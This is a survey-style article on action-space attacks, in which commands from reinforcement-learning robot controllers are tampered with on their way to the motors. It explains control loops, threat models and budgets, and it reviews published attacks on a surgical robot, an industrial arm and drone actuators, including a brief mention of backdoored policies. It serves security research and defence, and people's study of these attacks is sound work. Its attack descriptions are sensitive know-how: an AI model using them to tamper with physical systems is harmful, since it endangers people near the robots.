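# Action-space attacks on robots controlled by reinforcement learning

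## How a learned controller drives a robot

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a numerical reward measures how well the action served the task, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Robotics researchers use this method to make controllers for walking machines, drones and other robots whose physics is hard to handle with hand-written equations. Training produces a policy, which is a function, nearly always a neural network, that turns the robot's measurements into commands for its motors.

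A command from the policy passes through memory, software, wiring and sometimes a radio link before it reaches the motor. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) use the term "action-space attack" for an attacker changing the command along this path. Judging what such an attack can do requires knowing how the controller works without interference.

### One turn of the control loop

*Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes, from sensor to motor, the walking controller of the Booster T1, a humanoid robot from a Beijing company. The policy runs every 20 milliseconds (50 hertz). An inertial measurement unit (IMU, a device that senses rotation and acceleration) supplies the body's turning rate and the direction of gravity, and the motors return the angle and speed of twelve joints. The software adds the walking speed and turn rate that a person has set on a joystick, a clock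 signal for the rhythm of the steps, and the policy's previous command. The policy converts these 47 numbers into a new command of twelve numbers, one per joint, in less than a millisecond.

Each output a is an offset from a default joint angle q₀, which gives the joint a target angle q_des = q₀ + a. The robot's computer sends the target to the motor driver, the electronics that power the motor, and a small controller on the driver works out the torque:

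τ = k_p (q_des − q) − k_d q̇

Here q is the joint's measured angle and q̇ is its measured speed. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second resists motion like a damper. This is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller. If k_p is 100 newton-metres per radian, a resting joint 0.1 radian short of its target gets 10 newton-metres of torque. The joint and body move, the sensors measure the new state, and the next cycle begins. Wang and colleagues measured 9 to 12 milliseconds between sending a command and detecting the first change in joint position, so a command takes roughly half a cycle to have a measurable effect.

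The T1's policy works from nearly raw measurements. Other robots have policies that need some quantities no sensor measures directly, so software has to estimate them. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23.5 kg robotic bicycle that balances, hops and jumps onto tables. The policy needs the bicycle's forward speed through space, which software estimates by combining the IMU signal with position fixes from a motion-capture system in the laboratory.

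A racing drone has a harder job when it must estimate its state without outside help. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe the software their team at Delft University of Technology wrote for a quadcopter supplied by the race organizers. The drone takes 90 camera images a second. One neural network picks out the racing gates in each image, and the software calculates the drone's position from them using a stored map of the gates and their dimensions. An extended Kalman filter combines this position with accelerometer readings at 1,000 hertz and gyroscope readings at 2,000 hertz. The filter predicts the drone's next state from the latest motion data and corrects the prediction whenever a new position arrives, with larger corrections for more reliable positions. The policy receives only the resulting estimate.

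### Fast loops inside slow ones

On most of these robots, the policy is the slowest part of the control chain. The bicycle robot's policies issue targets at 50 hertz, its main computer exchanges data with the motors and sensors at 1,000 hertz, and the PD controllers in its jumping actuators run at 8,000 hertz. These controllers therefore run 160 cycles for each command from the policy. A policy rate of 50 hertz is nearly standard for walking robots. *Chasing Autonomy* (2026) uses it for a running humanoid, and *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) uses it on the Unitree G1, a 29-joint humanoid, with low-level control at 500 hertz.

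Control is split this way for stability. Wang and colleagues found that a fast PD loop keeps the real robot steadier than a policy that outputs torques directly. But the inner loop, which runs at 8,000 hertz, only reduces the gap between the joint and the target it receives. It cannot check whether that target is sensible, so it tracks bad targets as well as good ones.

### What a command can be

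Policies for legged robots usually command joint position targets, as on the T1. A wheel has no meaningful target angle, so Bokser and colleagues set k_p to zero for the bicycle robot's rear wheel and let the policy command its speed. A policy can also command torque directly, without a PD loop.

Quadcopter designers have a similar choice. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) sorts learned controllers by whether they command a velocity, a collective thrust with body rates, or the thrust of each rotor. With a velocity command, conventional software determines how the drone should tilt. Collective thrust and body rates set the total push of the rotors and the speed of rotation about each axis, which human racing pilots also control from their sticks. With single-rotor commands, the policy handles all of the control. Bahnam and colleagues' network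 sends motor commands at 500 hertz with no inner controller, and a command can go from zero to full throttle within 2 milliseconds.

An error of the same numerical size has a different effect in each of these formats. An error in a position target moves the joint to the wrong angle and holds it there. An error in a torque command accelerates the limb for as long as the error lasts, and an error in a body rate command makes the drone keep turning.

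The policy can run on the robot or on a separate computer. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a separate computer runs the policy and sends thrust and body-rate commands to a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter whose onboard controllers track them. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one desktop computer runs the policies of all the racing drones at once. The MonoRace network runs on the flight controller itself.

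### Feedback

The policy chooses each command from fresh measurements instead of playing back a planned series of movements. Those measurements already contain the result of its last command, so it can correct for whatever went wrong. Much of the robustness of learned controllers comes from this feedback. Wang and colleagues let a 10 kg ball strike the T1 while it was stepping in place, which pushed its torso well out of position. The sensors registered only the tilting body and the displaced joints, not the ball itself, and the policy shifted the robot's footing until it was stable again a few steps later.

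The same mechanism applies to any disturbance. A shove, a slippery floor and a command disrupted on its way to the motor all show up in the policy's observations as a body that is out of position.

There is a subtlety in how the previous command enters the loop. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026), which simulates the G1, writes the policy's input at step t as

p_t = O(x_t, c_t, a_{t−1})

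where O is the software that assembles the input, x_t is the state of the simulated robot, c_t the movement the operator wants, and a_{t−1} the network's own last output, before the software has turned it into joint targets. The input thus holds an exact record of what the policy put out. What the motors actually received leaves a trace only in the motion of the body, and the policy has to infer it from there, if it does so at all.

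The policy also cannot react to a bad command until the robot has begun to move wrongly and a new control cycle has started.

### Clipping and saturation

Motors have limits, and the software around a policy enforces limits of its own. The usual device is clipping: a number above the allowed maximum becomes the maximum, and one below the minimum becomes the minimum. For a command a with limits a_min and a_max,

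clip(a) = min(max(a, a_min), a_max)

In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, the software clips each raw output to the range from −20 to 20, multiplies it by 0.25 and adds it to a fixed offset for the joint. The policy can therefore move a joint's target by at most 5 in either direction from that offset. If the unit is the radian, as is usual for joint angles, 5 is most of a full turn, and the joint will reach its mechanical limit first. Some systems apply several limits in sequence. The drone model in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) maps an output between −1 and 1 to a thrust, computes the motor speeds that would produce the commanded forces, and then keeps those speeds between a minimum and a maximum.

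A command at the edge of its range is saturated. Near the edge, clipping limits changes in only one direction. If the range is −1 to 1 and the policy commands 0.95, adding 0.2 raises the executed action, the one the actuator receives, by only 0.05, but subtracting 0.2 lowers it by the full 0.2. Saturation also weakens feedback, because a rotor already at full speed cannot spin faster to correct a fall.

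### How the policy learns

The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) write as (S, A, P, R, γ) in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. S is the set of states the robot and its surroundings can be in, and A is the set of actions, here the commands. P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. R is the reward for taking an action in a state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Real robots satisfy this only roughly because their sensors miss part of the state, so Wang and colleagues treat the T1's problem as partially observable.

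The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead (two seconds at 50 hertz) has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one. Training aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. On the T1, the reward increases when the robot matches the commanded speed and swings its feet in rhythm, and decreases for heavy torques, slipping feet and abrupt changes from one command to the next. A simulated episode ends early if the body sinks too low, and the robot then receives no further reward.

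Two further functions matter for everything that follows. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses every action. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the first action is a, whatever the policy would have preferred, and the policy chooses all the later ones:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E denotes the average over the possible next states. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s), called the advantage, puts a price on a single departure from the policy's habits. It is positive if a is better than what the policy does on average in that state and negative if it is worse.

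Most of these robots learned with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In its usual form it is an actor-critic method, meaning that it trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates V. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lays out one iteration. The current policy runs for a while and the algorithm stores what happened, typically from a great many simulated robots in parallel (4,096 in *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking*). During this phase the actor puts out a probability distribution over commands, so the robots try slightly different things. The algorithm then estimates the advantage Â of each action tried, shifts the actor towards actions with a positive advantage, and trains the critic to predict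 returns more accurately. The quantity that the actor's update maximizes is the average of

min(ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â)

where ρ is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once an action has become 20 percent more likely, making it likelier still earns nothing. Without some such brake, one batch of data could push the policy much too far. This clipping acts on probabilities during training and is unrelated to the clipping of commands on the robot.

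The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that is unavailable on a real robot. The T1's critic received the exact speed of the body and the force of every simulated push. After training, Wang and colleagues exported only the policy to the robot. It worked there because the simulation had varied the robot's mass, the friction of the ground and the delay between sensor and motor (from 0 to 20 milliseconds) between runs.

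### Learned controllers on real machines

In April 2025 the MonoRace drone flew a course of eleven gates in an Abu Dhabi hall at up to 28 metres per second. It won the time trial for autonomous drones, then a knockout tournament in which it met three human world-champion pilots. The published results don't include a finishing time for either side in the final. Faster policies were less reliable. The team's safest policy, which was much slower than the winning ones, completed 88 percent of its 43 flights, and the team attributed most of the failures to hardware or development work.

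Walking robots have a similar record. Zhang and colleagues tested a G1 on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, twenty times each, and their best policy succeeded in 85 to 95 percent of attempts, depending on the terrain. A policy trained only on randomized simulations succeeded in 45 percent of attempts on the stairs. The bicycle robot made fifteen table jumps in a row, using motion capture to track its position.

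The researchers ran all these trials themselves, using policies they had trained, and the G1 and the racing drone still failed fairly often without any attack. Anyone testing an attack on such a robot therefore also needs to count how often the robot fails without it.

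## What counts as an action-space attack

At control step t, a policy π turns an observation o_t into a command a_t = π(o_t). In an action-space attack, somebody deliberately adds a perturbation δ_t to the command after the policy has issued it, and the actuator receives

ã_t = clip(a_t + δ_t), where ‖δ_t‖ ≤ b

The bars denote a measure of size, and b is the attacker's budget for one step. The robot's next state depends on the executed action ã_t, but the policy has access only to its commanded action a_t. The policy then observes the new state correctly and chooses its next command. Its training ended before the attack began, and the attacker does not change its weights. Papers call this policy the victim, or sometimes the nominal policy.

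Control engineers separated the two signals well before learned policies reached robots. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) models a machine controlled over a network, with u for the signal the controller computes and ũ for the signal that arrives. It defines normal behaviour as requiring that u and ũ are equal, the sensor readings arrive unaltered and there is no fault. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) writes the attack on a learned policy as a_t + δ_t, with no clipping step. On a robot, the physical effect depends on ã_t − a_t, which clipping can make smaller than δ_t.

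### Replacing, mixing, delaying, dropping and replaying

Adding a perturbation δ to the command a can also represent replacing or blending commands. An attacker who replaces a with another command c is in effect adding δ = c − a, and one who sends the mixture (1 − α)a + αc is adding δ = α(c − a). *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two decision processes that use these forms to train tolerant policies. In one, an altered command replaces the original with a fixed probability, and in the other, the robot executes a blend of the two.

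A delay of d steps gives δ_t = a_{t−d} − a_t. Replaying recorded commands gives the same expression with a much older command in place of a_{t−d}. The effect of dropping a command depends on the motor driver, which might hold the last target or cut the power.

An attacker can delay, drop or replay commands without understanding what they mean. Teixeira and colleagues note that a replay attack needs no knowledge of the system. However, these attacks give the attacker poor control over the size of δ. A one-step delay does almost nothing when a humanoid stands still, because its commands barely change, but in mid-stride the same delay can shift several joint targets at once. Even then, a policy trained with varied delays, as the Booster T1's was, may cope with a short one.

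### What an attacker reads, writes and knows

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can do. Teixeira and colleagues describe an attacker by prior knowledge of the system, by the signals the attacker can read and by the signals the attacker can alter. An eavesdropper, for instance, reads everything and disturbs nothing. In this section's symbols, their attacker is a function

δ_t = g(K, I_t)

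where K is what the attacker knew beforehand and I_t is everything the attacker has read up to step t.

Papers on learned policies specify these terms quite differently. In the white-box attack by Lee and colleagues (2019), the attacker can alter the stream of commands, run the victim's training environment to simulate what comes next, and read the victim's network to compute gradients. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) describes a black-box attacker that has no access to the network. It still needs a working copy or a stand-in of both the victim and its environment to practise on, which would be hard to obtain for a commercial robot. It needs less access during the attack itself. A version that read only the victim's commands and the distance to the attacker's goal did better than one that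 also read the victim's observations.

An attacker may also be able to alter only some of the action values, or only some of the time steps. Salehi and Pattabiraman consider a drone whose policy outputs four values (pitch, roll, thrust and a gain that scales overall speed). Their attacker may alter one or several of these, for a short or long time. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid controllers against a learned attacker, also caps the number of time steps the attacker may alter in an episode. The reasoning is that a walking robot is vulnerable at a few critical moments, so an attacker who disturbs every time step equally wastes effort on those when the robot is robust.

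Attacks also differ in their goals. The 2019 attack tries to make the victim's total reward as low as possible. The 2020 attack is targeted, meaning it tries to bring the victim to a particular place. Low reward is a rough stand-in for harm, since a robot can finish its job on time and still hit someone on the way. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which tampering with observations made controllers break their safety limits without lowering task reward.

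### Measuring the budget

A command for a robot with several joints is a list of numbers, and the size of a change to that list can be measured in several ways, usually with norms. The l∞ norm is the largest single change, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. The table gives the largest change each limit allows for the T1's twelve joint targets with a budget of 0.1 radian, and the extra torque that change causes before the joint starts to move. The torques assume the illustrative stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian from the previous section.

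| Limit | One joint altered | All twelve altered equally |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ ≤ 0.1 | 0.1 rad (10 N·m) | 0.1 rad each (10 N·m each) |
| l2 ≤ 0.1 | 0.1 rad (10 N·m) | 0.029 rad each (2.9 N·m each) |
| l1 ≤ 0.1 | 0.1 rad (10 N·m) | 0.008 rad each (0.8 N·m each) |

The best attack also depends on the choice of norm. Suppose that for small changes the damage is roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where gᵢ measures how sensitive the outcome is to joint i. Under an l∞ limit, the attacker moves every joint by the full amount in its harmful direction. Under an l2 limit, the best perturbation is proportional to g, so more sensitive joints are changed more. Under an l1 limit, the attacker puts the entire perturbation into the single most sensitive joint. For this reason, Lee and colleagues used l1 limits for sparse attacks and l2 limits for dense ones in their 2019 experiments.

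A budget can also limit perturbations over a window of H steps. One norm measures the perturbation at each step, and a second combines those measurements into a total that cannot exceed B. If the second norm is l1 and B and H are both 5, the attacker can use 1 unit of the budget on every step or all 5 on a single step. Clipping limits the benefit of concentrating the budget on fewer steps. If each entry of a command must lie between −1 and 1, no entry can change by more than 2, whatever the budget.

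A norm combines command values without accounting for their units. For the drone with four command values, an l2 limit adds squared angles to squared thrust, so the result depends on how the programmer scaled each number. Fan and colleagues set their limits in raw units and therefore needed different ones for different tasks, from 0.05 to 0.20 for most of their simulated cars and drones but 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator. Those limits apply to observations, but limits on commands have the same problem, so a budget of 0.05 in one paper may not be comparable to a budget of 0.05 in another.

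In a footnote of their 2019 paper, Lee and colleagues say the budget could represent either the energy needed to influence an actuator or how hard the attack is to notice. The energy reading makes little sense for an attacker who overwrites a number in memory, because writing a large number takes no more energy than writing a small one. That leaves detection, but they defer defining a measure of detectability to future work. In earlier work by Teixeira and colleagues, the controller has an alarm that compares measured behaviour with a model's prediction, and the attacker tries to drive the system into an unsafe state without setting it off. This criterion is harder to compute than a norm but closer to the attacker's actual problem.

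### Neighbouring threats

An observation attack alters the policy's input. In the notation of Fan and colleagues, the victim computes a_t = π(o_t + δ_t) and the robot executes that command as issued, so a log of the policy's outputs would contain the bad command. In an action-space attack, the same log contains sensible commands for correct observations, and Salehi and Pattabiraman point out that a check on the policy's inputs finds nothing wrong.

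Lee and colleagues argued in 2020 that a well-trained victim whose observations have not been tampered with will tend to counteract δ at the next step and may cancel its effect. They therefore expected targeted attacks on commands to be harder, and possibly less effective, than targeted attacks on observations.

An attack's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an action-space attack. *BadWAM* (2026) describes an "action-only" attack on robot controllers that predict the coming scene together with their own actions. The attack alters the camera image, and "action-only" refers to its goal, which is to push the resulting commands as far as possible from the normal ones. It cut one controller's success rate from 96.5 to 43.1 percent. Forging the T1's joystick commands is also an attack on the policy's input, because the policy receives the operator's desired speed as an input, though an engineer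 might well call it command injection.

Forces from outside bypass the command altogether. Leaving out noise, Teixeira and colleagues write the motion of the system as

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B ũ_k + F f_k

where x is the state, ũ the control signal that arrives and f a physical disturbance. The matrices B and F describe where each of them acts on the system. A twist applied by hand to a robot's knee can act exactly where the knee motor does, and the two are then physically interchangeable. A shove to the torso is different, because no motor acts on the torso from outside, and no change to the joint commands reproduces the shove exactly. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a method for training tolerant policies, mostly uses such forces. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups them with changed physical parameters as perturbations of the dynamics. Pan,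 Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat a changed distribution of body mass as an attack on the environment.

A hostile agent in the same environment, such as an opposing player, attacks by behaving in ways the victim handles badly, without tampering with the victim's inputs or outputs.

Poisoning and backdoors corrupt the policy itself. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report a case in which altering 0.025 percent of the training data planted a behaviour that stayed dormant until a trigger appeared. When the trigger appears, the policy itself issues the harmful command, and the control link delivers it unchanged. Some researchers also study "action poisoning", in which the attacker tampers with actions during training so that the agent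 learns what the attacker wants. The tampering happens in the same place as in an action-space attack, but the lasting damage is to the policy.

### Hard cases

A worn motor that delivers 80 percent of the commanded torque produces the same motion as an attacker who multiplies the torque command by 0.8. Teixeira and colleagues therefore model physical attacks with the same term that fault diagnosis uses for faults. *Keep on Going* also equates the two, and perturbs a humanoid's commands partly because slow and worn actuators already distort them. The definition above requires an attack to be deliberate, but sensors can't measure intent.

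The distinction between attacks and faults still matters for testing because an attacker can choose when to act, for example by waiting until the robot is on one leg. A controller that has withstood random faults may therefore fail under a deliberately timed perturbation of the same size. A controller that withstands the worst perturbation within a budget also withstands every fault within that budget, but an experiment can only test the worst perturbation found, which may not be the worst possible.

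Many policies receive their own past commands as input, so classifying an attack can depend on which record of those commands the software keeps. If the software stores each command as the policy issued it, as the simulated G1's software does, an action-space attack leaves that input uncorrupted. If the software reads the command back from a place the attacker has overwritten, the attack corrupts both the motor's command and the policy's next observation, which makes it an action-space attack combined with an observation attack. An attacker who altered only the stored record and let the true command through would be attacking observations. Salehi and Pattabiraman feed their on-board software a history of what they call previously executed actions, but write them with the symbol for the policy's own output. During an attack, the executed actions differ from the policy's output, and a defence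 that relies on this history could behave differently depending on which it gets.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of these models predict a chunk, meaning a sequence of future commands a_t, …, a_{t+H−1}, from one observation. Most of them learn by imitating demonstrations, but the definition of an action-space attack doesn't depend on how the policy learned. The whole chunk counts as one long command, and a budget over a window suits it. However, chunking makes the victim slower to correct for an attack. If a robot executes 50 commands at 50 hertz before its next observation, an attacker who alters the first one has up to a second before the model can respond.

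Finally, an attacker may tamper below the low-level controller. On the T1 this means adding a torque δ_τ after the PD controller has done its sum. The motor then receives

k_p (q_des − q) − k_d q̇ + δ_τ = k_p (q_des + δ_τ/k_p − q) − k_d q̇

The right-hand side is the ordinary PD formula with a shifted target. At a stiffness of 100, adding 10 newton-metres has the same effect as moving the joint target by 0.1 radian, as long as the motor stays within its limits. The PD loop stops the joint from running away but doesn't remove the error. A controller with an added integral term, which grows for as long as an error lasts, would eventually cancel a constant δ_τ but would be less effective against one that kept changing. If the attacker replaces the torque instead of adding to it, neither the PD controller nor the policy affects what the motor does. All of these are action-space attacks in the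 broad sense, because the tampering happens between the policy and the actuator, but an attack budget is hard to interpret unless the author specifies the point at which it applies.

### Inputs and outputs in the literature

Researchers have studied attacks on a policy's observations far more than attacks on its actions. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the state, the action, the reward or the model, and reports that most target the state. Of the 24 papers in its summary table, 14 are marked for state and 6 for action, and only 2 of those 6 are marked for action alone.

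Going by the survey's own descriptions, the 2019 attack by Lee and colleagues is the only one of these six, and of all 24, that clearly alters the commands of a trained policy. Of the other five papers, two are about stealing a copy of a policy by watching what it does, one feeds false observations to selected members of a team, one plants a backdoor, and one steers an agent towards a policy of the attacker's choosing. The table lists the 2019 attack as a black-box attack at training time, but it is a white-box attack on an agent that has already been trained.

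*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) briefly reviews attacks on things other than the state, and cites only the 2019 paper for the action space. Five years earlier, the survey by Ilahi and colleagues covered only two papers in its section on action-space attacks, both from one group at Iowa State University.

The newest surveys of robots built on large models don't fill the gap. Li and colleagues divide attacks on deployed vision-language-action models into jailbreaks through language, altered images and physical interventions, but have no category for altered commands. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers. Its table of threats has thirteen entries, one of which covers both "action manipulation" and ways of evading a robot's safety guards.

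Survey authors choose what to include, so none of these figures is a complete count. The gap is also specific to machine learning, where little work examines how a learned policy behaves when its commands are altered. In control systems, Lee and colleagues traced work on attack detection and recovery back to 1989.

Differences in access probably explain much of the imbalance. An attacker can put a misleading picture in front of a camera without breaking into anything, whereas altering a command usually requires getting inside the robot. Pan and colleagues state that their attackers are weaker than one who could compromise the robot's software. A sceptic might add that an attacker with that much access can simply crash the robot and has little practical need for carefully sized perturbations.

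The best reply is that an attacker may be able to change some parts of the system but not others. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the policy is stored in read-only memory, where the attacker cannot change it, while the commands must be stored in writable memory because the software recomputes them at every step. An attacker who can change only the commands cannot rewrite the controller, and may prefer to push the robot slowly off course rather than cause a crash that would prompt an investigation. This reply depends on the assumption that commands in real machines are easier to reach than the rest of the system.

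## Which robots are exposed to altered commands

An action-space attack on a learned controller is a realistic threat to a robot only if four things hold:

1. An attacker can write to the control link, the path a command takes from the policy to the actuator.
2. The change arrives in time and lasts long enough to move the robot.
3. The layers below the point of attack, such as motor controllers and safety checks, don't cancel it.
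4. The robot runs a learned policy.

Security researchers have altered commands on real machines and made them move in ways their operators did not intend. But in most of those tests, a person or an ordinary program was controlling the machine. How much else an attacker can reach by the same route depends on which layer they attack.

### Network and radio links

RAVEN II is a research robot for surgery, with two arms of seven joints each. It is not approved for use on patients. A surgeon works at a console, and a network carries each movement as a command to the computer that drives the arms. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) connected their own computer to this network and tampered with the commands while engineering students used the robot to move rubber blocks across a pegboard.

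The operator in such a test takes the place of an autonomous robot's policy, watching the result of each command and choosing the next. Changing the commands but not the video is therefore an action-space attack on a human controller. Bonaci and colleagues randomly scaled the commanded movements, reversed the opening and closing of the grippers, and inverted the arms completely. A single altered gripper command could disrupt the task. Altered positions were the hardest to notice, as long as they stayed within the allowed region. Of the five students who rated these attacks, one appears not to have noticed anything. The others adapted within 1 to 1.5 seconds, even to a complete inversion, and everyone finished the task. Random combinations of the changes, however, caused dropped blocks, emergency stops and arms leaving their workspace.

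The robot received about 1,000 commands a second and still worked when 55 percent of them went missing at random, although grasping became difficult. At 90 percent it was almost unusable. Random delays of 100 to 500 milliseconds were more disruptive. A task that had taken three students 33 to 65 seconds took 154 to 361 seconds with the delays. Bonaci and colleagues delayed the robot's feedback as well as the commands, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of delayed commands.

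An attacker who had listened to the traffic could also replace the operator's commands entirely, because the robot accepted well-formed commands from any sender. Authentication prevents this by letting the robot verify who sent a message. Encrypting the link used about 3,000 kilobytes of memory and no noticeable processor time, but someone who controls the network can still delay or drop encrypted commands.

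The team attacked a wired link in a laboratory but expected a real attacker to target the last, wireless stretch of the connection. RAVEN II had already worked in the Mojave Desert over a wireless network that relied on a drone. A learned policy that runs on a computer separate from the robot, as the Crazyflie quadcopter's does, has the same weakness.

### Between the safety check and the motors

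Network encryption doesn't protect a command once the robot's own computer has decrypted it. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked the RAVEN II robot after decryption. Its control software turns the surgeon's movement into joint positions. A PID controller (a PD controller with an added integral term) turns those positions into motor torques, and a safety check compares the resulting currents with fixed limits. The commands then cross a USB connection to the electronics that drive the motors. The attack altered the commands after the safety check, and the electronics did not verify what they received.

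Their attacker needed an ordinary user account on the control computer, but no administrator rights and no copy of the robot's source code. They assumed the attacker had already got in through the hospital's network, citing real break-ins at hospitals but not demonstrating that step. The malicious code detected from the traffic to the motors when a surgeon was operating the arms, and acted only then.

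Random changes to the motor commands made the arms jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds and forced the robot into an emergency stop. In a few runs the jump broke the cables that move the arms.

### Commands in memory

The RAVEN II attack relied on new code running on the control computer. A data-only attack can change a command without adding code. The attacker exploits a memory error in a legitimate program to overwrite the values it uses, without changing the program's instructions or the order in which they run. Defences that look for foreign code or an unusual sequence of instructions therefore do not detect the attack.

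Salehi and Pattabiraman name data-only attacks as one way to overwrite a drone's commands in memory. They assume the attacker has this access and cite earlier security research for the technique. A command can stay in memory while the computer sends several messages to the motors. The bicycle robot's main computer exchanges data with the motors 20 times for each target from the policy. If the software stores the target once and resends it at each exchange, a single overwrite early in the cycle corrupts nearly 20 messages. The attacker has to repeat the overwrite for the next target.

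Robot software contains memory errors that attackers can exploit. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017), reports several in the controller of an ABB industrial arm. The controller's main computer had no protection against such exploits and no separation between its programs, so exploiting one error gave an attacker full control of it. The attacker could then have reached the commands in its memory, along with everything else there. On such a machine, a policy would be no safer than the commands unless it was stored in read-only memory, as Salehi and Pattabiraman assume it is.

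### Settings, middleware and data buses

Quarta and colleagues changed the stored settings in the controller of an ABB IRB140, a six-joint robot arm that lifts 6 kilograms and works inside a cage. They assumed an attacker who could connect to the controller over a network but had no valid password. When they halved the proportional gain of the first joint's position controller, the arm strayed from a programmed straight line by less than 2 millimetres, which is enough to ruin the part in some machining work.

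The program's commands reached the joint controller unchanged, so this was not strictly an action-space attack. The effect on the motor is similar, though. For the proportional term alone, halving the gain k_p gives

(k_p/2)(q_des − q) = k_p (q_des + δ − q), where δ = −(q_des − q)/2

so the change is equivalent to moving the joint's target halfway back to where the joint already is. The disturbance is largest when the arm lags far behind its target and disappears as it arrives. An attacker who changes a gain therefore has less choice over δ than one who rewrites the command at each step.

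The team also prepared false calibration settings meant to drive the arm past its physical limits. They didn't start the robot with these settings, because the test could have destroyed it. Instead, they showed the files to a technician who normally operated the arm, and the technician confirmed that the effects would be destructive.

In the same study, internet search services found 28 industrial robots directly reachable from outside. Of the 20 robotics specialists who answered the team's survey, 30 percent had robots accessible from the internet, and more than half did not consider an attack realistic. ABB fixed most of the flaws. *Rogue Robots* (2017), a companion report, praises the company for welcoming the findings and acting on them quickly.

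Inside the ABB controller, one computer plans the motion and another controls the joint motors, and the components accept each other's messages as genuine. Tools on the arm can connect through a CAN bus, a shared line that carries short messages between devices. Quarta and colleagues list this kind of bus as an entry point for someone with physical access, for example through a tool from another supplier. They did not test an attack on it, and they did not attack the link between the two computers because it wasn't exposed to the network.

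The way robots are built also suggests that attackers could alter commands through middleware, the software that passes messages between a robot's programs. RAVEN II's control program runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used middleware, but Alemzadeh and colleagues altered the motor commands as they left the control program for the hardware. If a robot's policy and motor driver are separate ROS programs, each command would travel between them as a ROS message, giving an attacker another place to change it.

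### Motor wiring

Commands can be altered even after they leave the last computer. Many actuators receive commands through pulse-width modulation (PWM), in which the width of each electrical pulse encodes the commanded value, such as the angle of a servo. Zhang (2022), in *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems*, explains that the wires between an actuator and its electronics can act as antennas. An attacker with a transmitter can add a signal to them from a distance, and the actuator cannot authenticate what it receives.

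In *Physical-Layer Attacks Against Pulse Width Modulation-Controlled Actuators* (2022), Dayanıklı, Sinha and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to create false PWM commands and fly a victim's uncrewed plane, according to *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024). Rahman and Akkaya report in *ConFIDe* that such interference has caused crashes and unauthorized manoeuvres in drones. *Attacking Electric Motors for Fun and Profit* lists further consequences of attacks on motors, including reduced torque, worn parts, over-rotated servos and fire.

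Attackers can also interfere with digital messages. *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling* (2022) reviews work on single-wire lines, where attackers who synchronized carefully with the transmission could set a chosen bit with up to 100 percent success. It also presents attacks on differential lines, in which two wires carry opposite signals so that interference affecting both cancels out. A CAN bus uses differential lines, but the result is about this type of wiring, not robots.

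Tampering with the motor wiring best matches the case of an attacker who can change only the commands. Encryption, read-only memory and software safety checks all act before the signal reaches the wire. Zhang proposes having the microcontroller monitor the signal on the wire and compare it with the intended value.

### Walking robots on the market

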